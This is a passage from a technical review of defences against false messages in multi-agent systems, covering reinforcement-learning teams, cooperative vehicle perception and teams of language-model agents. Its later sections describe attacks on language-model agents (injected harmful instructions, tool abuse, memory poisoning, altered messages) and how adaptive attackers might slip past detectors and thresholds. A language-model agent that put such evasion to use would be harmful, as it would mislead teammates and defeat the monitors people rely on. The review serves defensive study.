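The median filter gave steady protection. Each honest agent covered 8.4% of the cells against a self-interested sender that had trained with the median in place, and 8.5% when nobody lied. With the Gaussian-process filter, each honest agent covered 8.3% against the omniscient sender and 11.7% when nobody lied. Honest agents therefore did about equally well with either filter against attackers trained to beat it, but with the median filter their coverage was about that low even when nobody lied.

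The reward AME loses when there is no attack depends on the subset size *k*. In Food Collector, Sun and colleagues found that AME earned more reward without an attack when the subsets were larger. If a subset contains every message, AME becomes the ordinary undefended policy. They suggest training several policies with different subset sizes and switching between them in deployment, which would multiply the amount of training needed.

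Yu and colleagues attribute AME's poor results without attacks in their three tasks to its loss of information that only one agent has. Team size may have made this worse, because each team had five agents and so each agent received at most four messages. If one of the four is false, only half of the six possible pairs are clean, so a designer who wants the certificate for continuous actions has to use single messages instead of pairs.

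ADMAC had better no-attack performance than TarMAC in Predator Prey, which Yu and colleagues credit to its separate-effects policy.

### How the computation grows

If ten agents all watch each other, each needs nine predictors, one per teammate, which makes 90. The number is smaller when agents can see only their neighbours. Ten pistons in a row form nine neighbouring pairs, and each pair needs two predictors, for a total of 18.

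Kazari and colleagues also tried training one predictor per suspect and sharing it among all the agents observing that suspect, which reduces the number of predictors from 90 to 10. Detection was about as good as before. Against random actions, the AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag but rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm, perhaps because the shared predictor learned from more data. Sharing works only if the agents' observations have the same size and a similar structure. It reduces training but not running time, because each of the ten agents must still make nine predictions at every step.

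The form of the prediction also affects the size of the network. For an action of *d* numbers, the Gaussian predictor needs *d* outputs for the mean and d(d + 1)/2 for the covariance. For an action of five numbers, it needs 20 outputs, while the older detector with three bins per number needs 243. A network with 243 outputs also needs larger hidden layers to train well.

The Gaussian-process filter considers three hypotheses for each agent: truth and two kinds of lie. With six agents, there are 13 possible combinations if at most one agent lies (one with no liar and 6 × 2 = 12 with one liar), and 3⁶ = 729 if any number of them may lie.

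A higher, safer limit on the number of liars therefore requires more computation. For eight agents, a limit of one gives 17 explanations, two gives 129 and three gives 577. The calculation for each explanation also grows with the cube of the number of agents considered together, unless the designer uses a more efficient method. Going from six agents to twelve with at most one liar raises the count from 13 to 25 and makes each calculation about eight times as long, so the total grows roughly fifteenfold. Mitchell and colleagues did not optimise this step, because an agent considers only neighbours within communication range.

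AME runs its policy once for every subset of messages of a chosen size. Eight messages taken two at a time give 28 subsets, but twenty taken five at a time give 15,504. Larger subsets give each decision more information, but they tolerate fewer false messages. With twenty messages, most subsets of five contain no false messages as long as no more than two of the twenty are false. Most pairs remain clean with up to five false messages, and using pairs takes only 190 runs.

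Sampling some of the subsets takes less computation, but a long episode needs a large sample. Suppose two of the twenty messages are false, so that 55% of the subsets of five are clean. If the agent samples 101 subsets, the probability that most of them are clean is about 86%. With 1,001 subsets, the probability is about 99.97% at each step, but only about 95% that clean subsets are in the majority at every step of a 200-step episode.

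ADMAC's cost grows only in proportion to the number of messages. Each message passes through two small networks, so twenty messages need forty passes.

The work required by the theory-of-mind defence also grows in proportion to the number of teammates. Piazza and Behzadan warn that modelling what every other agent believes could be too much work for swarms of cheap robots, and suggest that each agent could track only teammates within a set radius. Their agents must also keep a value function, which designers usually discard after training.

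### From counts to running times

The designers of these defences mostly describe computation by counting networks or runs, but a rough calculation can convert those counts into time. In Sun and colleagues' version of Food Collector, a policy that reads two messages takes in 109 numbers, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units and scores nine actions. One run takes about 12,000 multiplications. On a processor that performs a billion multiplications per second, 28 runs would take about a third of a millisecond, and 15,504 runs would take almost 0.2 seconds. A third of a millisecond is negligible for nearly any robot, but 0.2 seconds could be too slow for a drone that has to choose an action ten times a second. A graphics processor could reduce the delay by running many subsets at once.

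*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) timed a detector for a related kind of system, teams of language-model agents. The detector looks for abnormal patterns in a model's internal activity. On one A100 graphics processor, extracting the activity took 2.3 milliseconds and comparing it with normal patterns took less than 1 millisecond. Together, these steps added 0.22% to the model's response time.

That percentage is so low partly because language models are slow; the reported figures imply a response time of about 1.5 seconds. The small networks in most reinforcement-learning experiments run far faster, so a check can easily take more computation than the decision it protects. For example, an agent with nine predictors, each about the size of its own policy, does roughly ten times as much computation as an agent with none.

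*CP-uniGuard* found that checking one group of agents that share sensor data took roughly the same time with every method compared. The paper's own method needs fewer checks. If exactly one of sixteen agents is malicious, a search that halves the group each time finds it in four checks, whereas testing agents one by one could take fifteen. The saving shrinks as the number of malicious agents grows, because fewer groups pass the check as a whole.

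### Data and training

Three of the six defences learn only from normal behaviour or ordinary team training. The action predictors need the most episodes. Kazari and colleagues used 5,000 for Multiwalker and Pistonball and 20,000 for Tag and World Comm. Episodes in the last two are much shorter, so Tag took at most half a million time steps, compared with up to a million for Multiwalker.

AME needs no more training computation than an ordinary policy. The Gaussian-process filter needs considerably more in the coverage task, because the designer has to train a second team around the finished encoder.

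ADMAC's estimator learned from about 300,000 labelled samples. A computer generates the labels, so nobody has to inspect messages. If five agents all broadcast at every step, each step yields 20 pairs of receiver and message, so 15,000 steps supply the whole dataset. Training the team's policy took 2,000 rounds of 6,000 steps, or 12 million steps. Collecting the labelled data added only about 0.1% to that total.

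Above all, the designer needs a simulator and a good guess about what attackers will do. An estimator trained on the wrong attacks may need new data, even if the data is easy to label.

Xue and colleagues' filter has the same requirement, and it also needs the original of every false message. R-MACRL then repeats the training in rounds. Starting with one attacker and one filter, ten rounds would mean training ten more of each and estimating the team's return for 121 attacker-filter pairings. Xue and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with eight V100 graphics processors. Many designers would not think the extra computation worthwhile, given R-MACRL's small gains over a single filter.

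### What agents have to send and see

Most of the defences work with the messages a team already sends. The Gaussian-process filter also needs a standard deviation sent with each latent value, which doubles the length of a message that would otherwise contain only the values.

The theory-of-mind defence can add much more message traffic, because each sender has to transmit its whole observation. In Mitchell and colleagues' version of the coverage task, an observation is two maps of 16 by 16 cells. Each cell takes one bit, so the message fits into 64 bytes. In Pistonball, an agent sees a colour image of 21,168 numbers, and sending one to every teammate at every step could overload a radio link.

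Visibility often limits these defences more than bandwidth does. Action predictors don't work on a teammate hidden behind a wall, and the theory-of-mind defence requires both the teammate's message and its next action. For teams whose members have different policies, Piazza and Behzadan suggest making the policies available to all teammates, as people publish encryption keys on a shared server. An attacker with access to the shared policies could test its lies on them.

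ADMAC and the detect-and-repair filter have the fewest requirements. Agents using them don't need to see their teammates, know their positions or receive longer messages, so a designer can use these defences where the other methods cannot work. Instead, both rely on training with simulated attacks.

### How many alarms are real

A detector adds another cost when it accuses a healthy agent. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement.

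Five agents that all watch each other form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of observer and suspect. If each pair independently produces a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, the probability of a normal episode with no alarms is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of normal episodes have at least one false alarm.

Now suppose that 1% of episodes are attacked and the team detects 95% of those attacks. In 10,000 episodes, the team detects 95 of the 100 attacks. About 1,803 of the 9,900 normal episodes also raise a false alarm, so only about 5% of the episodes with an alarm contain an attack.

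Requiring at least two observers to accuse an agent greatly reduces false alarms. Each suspect has four observers, and the probability that two or more of them wrongly accuse it is about 0.06%. With five suspects, false alarms occur in about 0.3% of normal episodes, or 29 in total. If the team still detects 95 attacks, 76% of its alarms are real.

| Per 10,000 episodes | Attacks detected | Normal episodes with an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
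|---|---|---|---|
| One observer is enough | 95 | 1,803 | 5% |
| Two must agree | 95 | 29 | 76% |
| Two must agree, and detection falls | 73 | 29 | 71% |
| Two must agree, but observers always err together | 95 | 485 | 16% |

The 76% figure depends on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that detection stays at 95% under the stricter rule, which misses attacks that only one observer can see. If the four observers detect attacks independently and at least one of them detects 95% of attacks, each detects about 53%, and at least two detect the same attack only 73% of the time. In Pistonball, where agents watch only the teammates next to them, the piston at each end has a single observer, so a rule that requires two could never flag it.

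The second assumption is that observers make mistakes independently. In practice, they watch the same teammate and have learned what is normal from the same episodes, so when a healthy agent does something rare but sensible, several observers will probably suspect it together. If they always make the same mistakes, the second observer adds nothing, and five suspects with a 1% false alarm rate each produce false alarms in 4.9% of normal episodes. Sharing one predictor among all observers may make their mistakes more alike.

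The published results of the KTH detectors are better than the first row of the table suggests, because their false positive rate already combines all observers. Kazari and colleagues measured detection times with false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. The team would then get 99 false alarms for every 95 correct ones, so about half the alarms would be real. But in the tests, one agent was the victim and the others watched it, so the rate seems to cover only alarms about that agent. If a team of five monitored every member, the share of alarms that are real would be closer to the 16% in the last row.

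All these shares depend on how common attacks are. If 10% of episodes were attacked instead of 1%, the one-observer rule would be right 37% of the time with the same detector.

### Choosing a response

How many false alarms a team can tolerate depends on what it does after an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *G* the benefit of responding to a real attack and *L* the loss from responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average when

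p × G > (1 − p) × L.

The benefit has to exceed 19 times the loss when p = 0.05, but only about a third of the loss when p = 0.76.

Removing an agent is the most drastic response. It stops both harmful actions and false messages, but the team loses a healthy agent's work if the alarm was false. Kazari and colleagues also mention replacing the agent, which limits this loss if the team has a spare.

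The team loses less by ignoring an agent's messages, since the agent keeps working and the team can start listening again later. But this doesn't stop the agent from taking harmful actions, and the team loses a lot when the agent knows something that no other agent does, as the scout does in the StarCraft battle.

The rest of the team can instead adjust its behaviour, for example by keeping a suspected teammate away from tasks that need two agents. This preserves more of the suspect's useful work, but the agents must learn to do this before the attack, as they do in Kazari and Dán's 2026 defence.

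A confidence weight also allows a gradual response to a doubtful message. In their image test, Mitchell and colleagues tried a size filter, which used a hard threshold to accept or reject each message, and a plausibility filter, which gave each message a weight between 0 and 1. They tuned both to give honest senders a similar average weight. With no attacker, accuracy was 72.0% with the size filter, 74.5% with the plausibility filter and 75.0% with no filter. The comparison is rough, since the filters also used different measures of suspicion, and the hard threshold may not explain the whole difference.

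Soft weights still need settings that act as a threshold. In the Gaussian-process filter these are the prior probabilities of lying, and in ADMAC they include the share of false messages in the training data. If the settings are too strict, every honest message loses influence, and no alarm alerts the designer to the problem. An operator also can't identify which drone to repair from a weight, as they could from an alarm.

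The threshold in the theory-of-mind defence is easy to set badly. For policies that choose actions at random, Piazza and Behzadan propose setting the limit at the mean difference between normal actions and the receiver's predictions during training. If normal differences are spread evenly around their mean, about half of honest actions will exceed it. A limit that only 1% of normal actions exceed would wrongly flag fewer honest senders, but would let a liar deviate further from the predictions without being detected.

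Some systems can tolerate frequent false alarms because the correction each alarm triggers is quick and temporary. When the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* flags a language-model agent, the system regenerates the agent's response while steering the model's internal activity back towards normal. This takes 185.3 milliseconds, or 12.4% of the normal response time. If the detector flagged 18% of responses, corrections would add only about 2% to the average response time. False alarms would then do little harm, provided that steering a healthy agent does not make its answers worse.

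## Message checks for vehicles and language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far used small simulated games, with agents trained together by reinforcement learning. The systems in this section differ in both respects. Vehicles that share sensor data send each other hundreds of thousands of numbers at a time, and their networks learn from labelled object locations instead of a reward. Language-model agents exchange text, and designers usually assign their roles in written instructions instead of training them as a team. Results from these systems can show whether the ideas behind message checks work more widely, but not how well a particular check would protect a team trained by reinforcement learning.

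### How vehicles combine what they see

In collaborative perception, vehicles share information because one car may see a pedestrian whom a parked lorry hides from another. Each vehicle runs its laser scans through a neural network that produces a feature map, a grid of numbers describing the scene from above, and sends this map to other vehicles. A common size is 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers per cell, or 262,144 numbers in all. The receiver aligns the incoming maps with its own position and combines them with its own map. A second network then draws boxes around the objects it detects.

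A compromised vehicle can make small changes to its map that cause the receiver to miss objects or detect ones that are not there. Checking the sender's identity does not prevent this because a compromised vehicle still has valid credentials (*GCP*, 2025).

Researchers score these systems by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. In the results below, a predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. AP measures only detection, so these tests do not show how many crashes a defence would prevent.

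### Comparing the receiver's view with the combined view

*Among Us* (2023) introduced ROBOSAC, an early defence that uses the receiver's own sensors as a reference:

1. The vehicle detects objects from its own data alone.
2. It picks a random group of senders, adds their maps to its own and detects objects again.
3. If the two sets of boxes agree closely enough, it uses the combined result. If not, it tries another group.
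4. If no group agrees within a set number of tries, it relies on its own data.

With five senders, one of them compromised, four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the compromised sender. Seven random tries therefore include at least one such group about 97% of the time.

In a test of this case on 100 frames from V2X-Sim, a simulated driving dataset, the attack cut AP to 39.7, below the 63.5 that the vehicle achieved on its own. ROBOSAC raised it to 77.3, close to the 81.3 achieved with five honest senders. It processed about 14 frames per second when it had to search in every frame, and 37 when the team stayed the same and it could keep ignoring an attacker it had already found.

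### Testing each sender separately

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, tested each sender separately, with two checks. The first matches every box from the receiver's own data with a box from the combined data and calculates

loss = max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − overlap),

where p is the receiver's confidence in the object before adding the sender's map and p′ is its confidence afterwards. Suppose the receiver is 90% confident that it sees a car. If an honest sender raises this to 95% and the boxes overlap by 0.9, the loss is 0.1. If a false map lowers it to 30% and the overlap is 0.5, the loss is 1.1.

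New objects add nothing to this loss, so an honest sender can report a pedestrian that the receiver cannot see, but a compromised sender can also invent one. *CP-uniGuard* uses a score with the same property and acknowledges that attackers who invent matching objects in the receiver's blind spot may escape detection.

MADE's second check uses a network trained to reconstruct the changes that honest maps make to the combined map. A large reconstruction error suggests that the sender's map is abnormal. MADE compares the sender's scores on both checks with those of honest senders, using thresholds set to flag about 5% of honest senders.

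The table shows AP under a medium-strength attack. DAIR-V2X contains real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside sensor, and the roadside sensor is the compromised sender.

| Average precision | V2X-Sim | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 61.8 | 65.0 |
| No attack, MADE | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Attack, no defence | 36.4 | 36.6 |
| Attack, MADE | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| Attack, compromised sender always removed | 59.8 | 59.4 |

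In a test on V2X-Sim, MADE detected 95.8% of compromised senders and wrongly flagged 6.9% of honest ones. When the attacker's changes were half as large, the detection rate fell to 59.3%.

On the real recordings, MADE lost most of the benefit of cooperation when there was no attack. The vehicle alone had an AP of 59.4, and honest cooperation with the roadside sensor added about 5.5 points, but MADE kept only 1.2 of them. The first check alone would have kept nearly all of them (64.9) and done almost as well under attack (58.5). The second check was more useful on V2X-Sim, where adding it cut the false positive rate from 13.8% to 6.9%.

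### Training a detector on attacks

*CP-Guard+* (2025) subtracts the sender's map from the receiver's and gives the difference to a network trained to recognise attacks. Its designers generated 42,200 labelled examples for this training, using five kinds of attack. They compared it with the two older methods on V2X-Sim, with one compromised sender. The AP figures are averages over three kinds of attack.

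| | Average precision | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.2 | – |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 | 20.8 |
| MADE | 65.3 | 56.9 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| No attack | 79.9 | – |

At this attack strength, CP-Guard+ detected 97.4% of false maps and wrongly flagged 0.09% of honest ones. With smaller changes, it detected 82.1% of false maps. With these smaller changes, leaving the tested kind of attack out of the training data lowered the average detection rate to 73.6%, and lowered the rate for one kind of attack from 57% to 29%. Xue and colleagues' message filter had a similar weakness when attackers changed their methods. The CP-Guard+ tests did not include an attacker that tried to evade the detector.

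CP-uniGuard searches by splitting groups of senders. It needs no examples of attacks and adjusts its threshold using recent scores. On DAIR-V2X it reached an AP of 58.3, compared with an upper bound of 59.4, which the paper describes as performance without an attack. But the paper's figures for the upper bound, ROBOSAC and no defence all match those in the MADE paper, where 59.4 is the score after removing the compromised sensor. If the set-ups were the same, MADE did slightly better, at 59.2.

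The speed of these methods is also uncertain. The CP-uniGuard paper reports 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for each group check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 24 metres. It also reports 1.6 seconds per check for ROBOSAC with five agents, but the CP-Guard+ paper reports that ROBOSAC processed about 21 whole frames per second on the same model of graphics card. The two papers probably timed different parts of the process.

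### Using the previous frame as the reference

All these methods treat the receiver's own sensors as trustworthy. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *All Vehicles Can Lie*. Their method, PRBI, compares the objects detected in each frame with those in the last accepted frame, and takes the first frame as correct. The similarity score is the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both frames. It averaged about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack, so they set the threshold at 0.35.

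When the score falls below the threshold, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups and tests each group. The share of groups that pass helps it estimate the number of attackers. If the groups are random and there are *k* attackers, the probability that a group contains no attackers is about 1/2ᵏ, so a pass rate of one quarter suggests two attackers. PRBI also records which vehicles were in groups that passed, and excludes vehicles that were never in a passing group.

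In tests with five vehicles on V2X-Sim, PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and identified every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were compromised. In the main tests it wrongly excluded up to 6% of honest vehicles. It recovered 79% to 87% of the AP lost to the attacks. It also found attackers that sent false data only in every third or fifth frame.

However, a threshold on the whole scene can miss a small but dangerous change. If one of ten objects disappears, the similarity is 9/10, well above the threshold. If that object were a pedestrian in the road, the attack would be dangerous, although Yu, Wu and colleagues argue that an attack which leaves the score high does little harm. Since each accepted frame becomes the next reference, an attacker might also introduce false data gradually, but the paper did not test this.

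### When several vehicles are compromised

Coordinated attacks are harder to detect. When Zhao and colleagues let one attacker control two of the three senders, MADE achieved an AP of 53.8, compared with 57.4 for a perfect detector. With all three senders compromised, its AP fell to 44.0, below the 49.6 from ignoring all three. The attacker had spread the harm across several maps, so each one looked less suspicious.

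He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLST* that false maps can also support each other and mislead defences that rely on a single measure of agreement. GLST combines three measures: overall similarity, local differences at several scales, and whether the sender's map fits the layout of objects the receiver sees. It kept an AP of 69 on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, when four attackers sent maps designed to look honest. This figure uses a more lenient overlap threshold of 0.3, so it is not comparable with those above. The attackers chose their changes independently, so the test did not cover a coordinated attack.

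Some systems save bandwidth by sending only the parts of the map that seem most useful to the receiver, which can make messages harder to check. As He and colleagues point out, this leaves less overlapping data to compare and can give false data in those parts more influence.

### Detecting suspect language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents often work in rounds. Each agent reads the task and its neighbours' latest messages, then writes a reply. A false message can spread through the team as agents repeat it or act on it.

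Several detectors represent the team as a graph, with agents as points and communication links as lines between them. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples to recognise harmful agents by their messages and position in the graph, then cuts their communication links. BlindGuard learns only from normal behaviour.

XG-Guard, presented in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also adapts to the conversation. It summarises the theme of the discussion as a vector and measures how far each agent's messages are from it, both as whole sentences and word by word. This should expose an agent that starts giving unrelated instructions, but it may miss one that gives a relevant, wrong answer.

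*When Agents Go Rogue* criticises graph-based detectors for assuming that harmful messages are obvious and that agents communicate in regular rounds. Its own detector examines the internal activity of the agents' models. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 against subtle attacks when agents communicated in rounds, 0.22 higher than the graph-based methods. But the detector needs access to that activity, which an agent's operator may not have if another company runs the model.

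### SAIGuard: checking a message before delivery

The graph-based detectors usually act after an agent has produced a harmful message, when it may already have leaked private data or misled others. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, tried to stop harmful messages before delivery. Their method works as follows:

1. It encodes each agent's role, memory, tools and past exchanges as a vector, and attaches the new message to its recipient's vector.
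2. A graph neural network passes information along the team's links. Each of its two layers stands for one round of communication.
3. A decoder that has learned from normal conversations tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole team.
4. If the reconstruction error for any agent or for the team is above its threshold, SAIGuard flags the message.

The thresholds come from errors in normal conversations:

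threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of an error from the median. If the median error is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2, the threshold is about 1.89. Medians keep a few unusual conversations from distorting it.

SAIGuard blocks a harmful message that comes from outside the team. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

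The "simulation" is only a rough forecast, because training teaches the decoder to reconstruct the network's own states without comparing them with what the agents later wrote. In one test, removing the simulation lowered the F1 score from 98.7% to 96.0%, so most of the detection did not depend on it.

### How well the language-model defences worked

Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight agents with three attack instances, using four arrangements of communication links. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The attacks inserted harmful instructions, abused the agents' tools, planted false information in their memory or altered messages in transit. A team's answer usually counted as correct if at least half of its agents were right.

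Each cell gives task accuracy, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Accuracy / attack success (%) | Instructions | Tools | Memory | Altered messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.6 / 19.3 | 40.2 / 54.1 | 52.7 / 51.2 | 77.7 / 14.0 | 63.8 / 34.6 |
| BlindGuard | 86.0 / 12.5 | 55.0 / 28.1 | 75.2 / 39.8 | 88.1 / 0.8 | 76.1 / 20.3 |
| G-Safeguard | 87.3 / 9.4 | 66.9 / 18.1 | 77.8 / 39.7 | 86.1 / 2.3 | 79.5 / 17.4 |
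| XG-Guard | 87.0 / 9.1 | 68.2 / 17.5 | 78.4 / 39.0 | 87.0 / 0.5 | 80.1 / 16.5 |
| SAIGuard | 88.0 / 8.5 | 88.2 / 9.6 | 94.3 / 3.4 | 89.0 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 5.4 |

SAIGuard's advantage was largest against attacks on tools and memory, and small against inserted instructions. It also had the lowest attack success rates in tests with 20, 50 and 80 agents.

Part of SAIGuard's advantage probably comes from how it handles harmful instructions in an agent's input. It replaces them with harmless ones so that the agent can go back to helping the team, whereas defences that isolate agents lose those agents' work. But this repair depends on the agent itself being trustworthy. If the agent's operator wanted it to deceive the others, asking it to rewrite a message would probably produce another false one.

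All four attacks came from earlier research, so they were not designed to evade SAIGuard. An adaptive attacker could look for false messages that produce a low reconstruction error.

The evidence on false alarms is also limited. In the same test as above, 98.4% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.0% of the harmful ones. If three in eight messages were harmful, as the number of attackers suggests, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one message in a thousand were harmful, only about 9% of flagged messages would be harmful. Shi and colleagues do not report accuracy without an attack, so the effect of these false alarms on accuracy is unknown.

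### What carries over from the small games

Comparing sources works well for vehicles because each has its own sensors. Two honest cars whose sensors cover the same junction should detect many of the same objects, much as nearby agents do in Mitchell and colleagues' coverage task. The vehicles also share an encoder, so their messages have the same form.

Agreement between language-model agents can be much weaker evidence. If eight agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, at least half of them are right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, as copies of one model reading the same document might, the figure stays at 80%. A false document could then mislead all of them into sending messages that agree.

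Vehicles and language-model agents can also isolate a suspect, but how much this hurts them depends on the information and tools they have left. A car that ignores all messages can still use its own sensors, while a language-model team may be unable to finish its task if it cuts off the only agent with access to a database.

Thresholds set from normal data work for both vehicles and language-model agents, although normal behaviour changes more in these settings than in a fixed game. CP-uniGuard's moving threshold adapts to new surroundings, but its designers warn that an attacker who knows the recent scores could stay just within the threshold. XG-Guard instead adapts its baseline for normal behaviour to each conversation.

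Defences that compare an agent's behaviour with a normal policy, such as the KTH detectors and the theory-of-mind defence, are harder to transfer to vehicles and language-model agents. A language-model agent's behaviour changes with its instructions, and several very different replies may be reasonable. A vehicle's feature map describes what it detects, not what it will do next. TrustCommNet and TIF can use movement to check driving and flying agents, but the perception defences in this section do not use movement.

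Text also lacks the fixed numerical form that many message filters require. SAIGuard uses a language model to turn text into vectors, but texts with similar vectors can differ in meaning in important ways. "The beacon is at (20, 30)" and "the beacon is at (40, 30)" differ by one digit, and their vectors may be almost the same. A check for unusual messages could accept either, but only the first would lead the fifth drone to the beacon.
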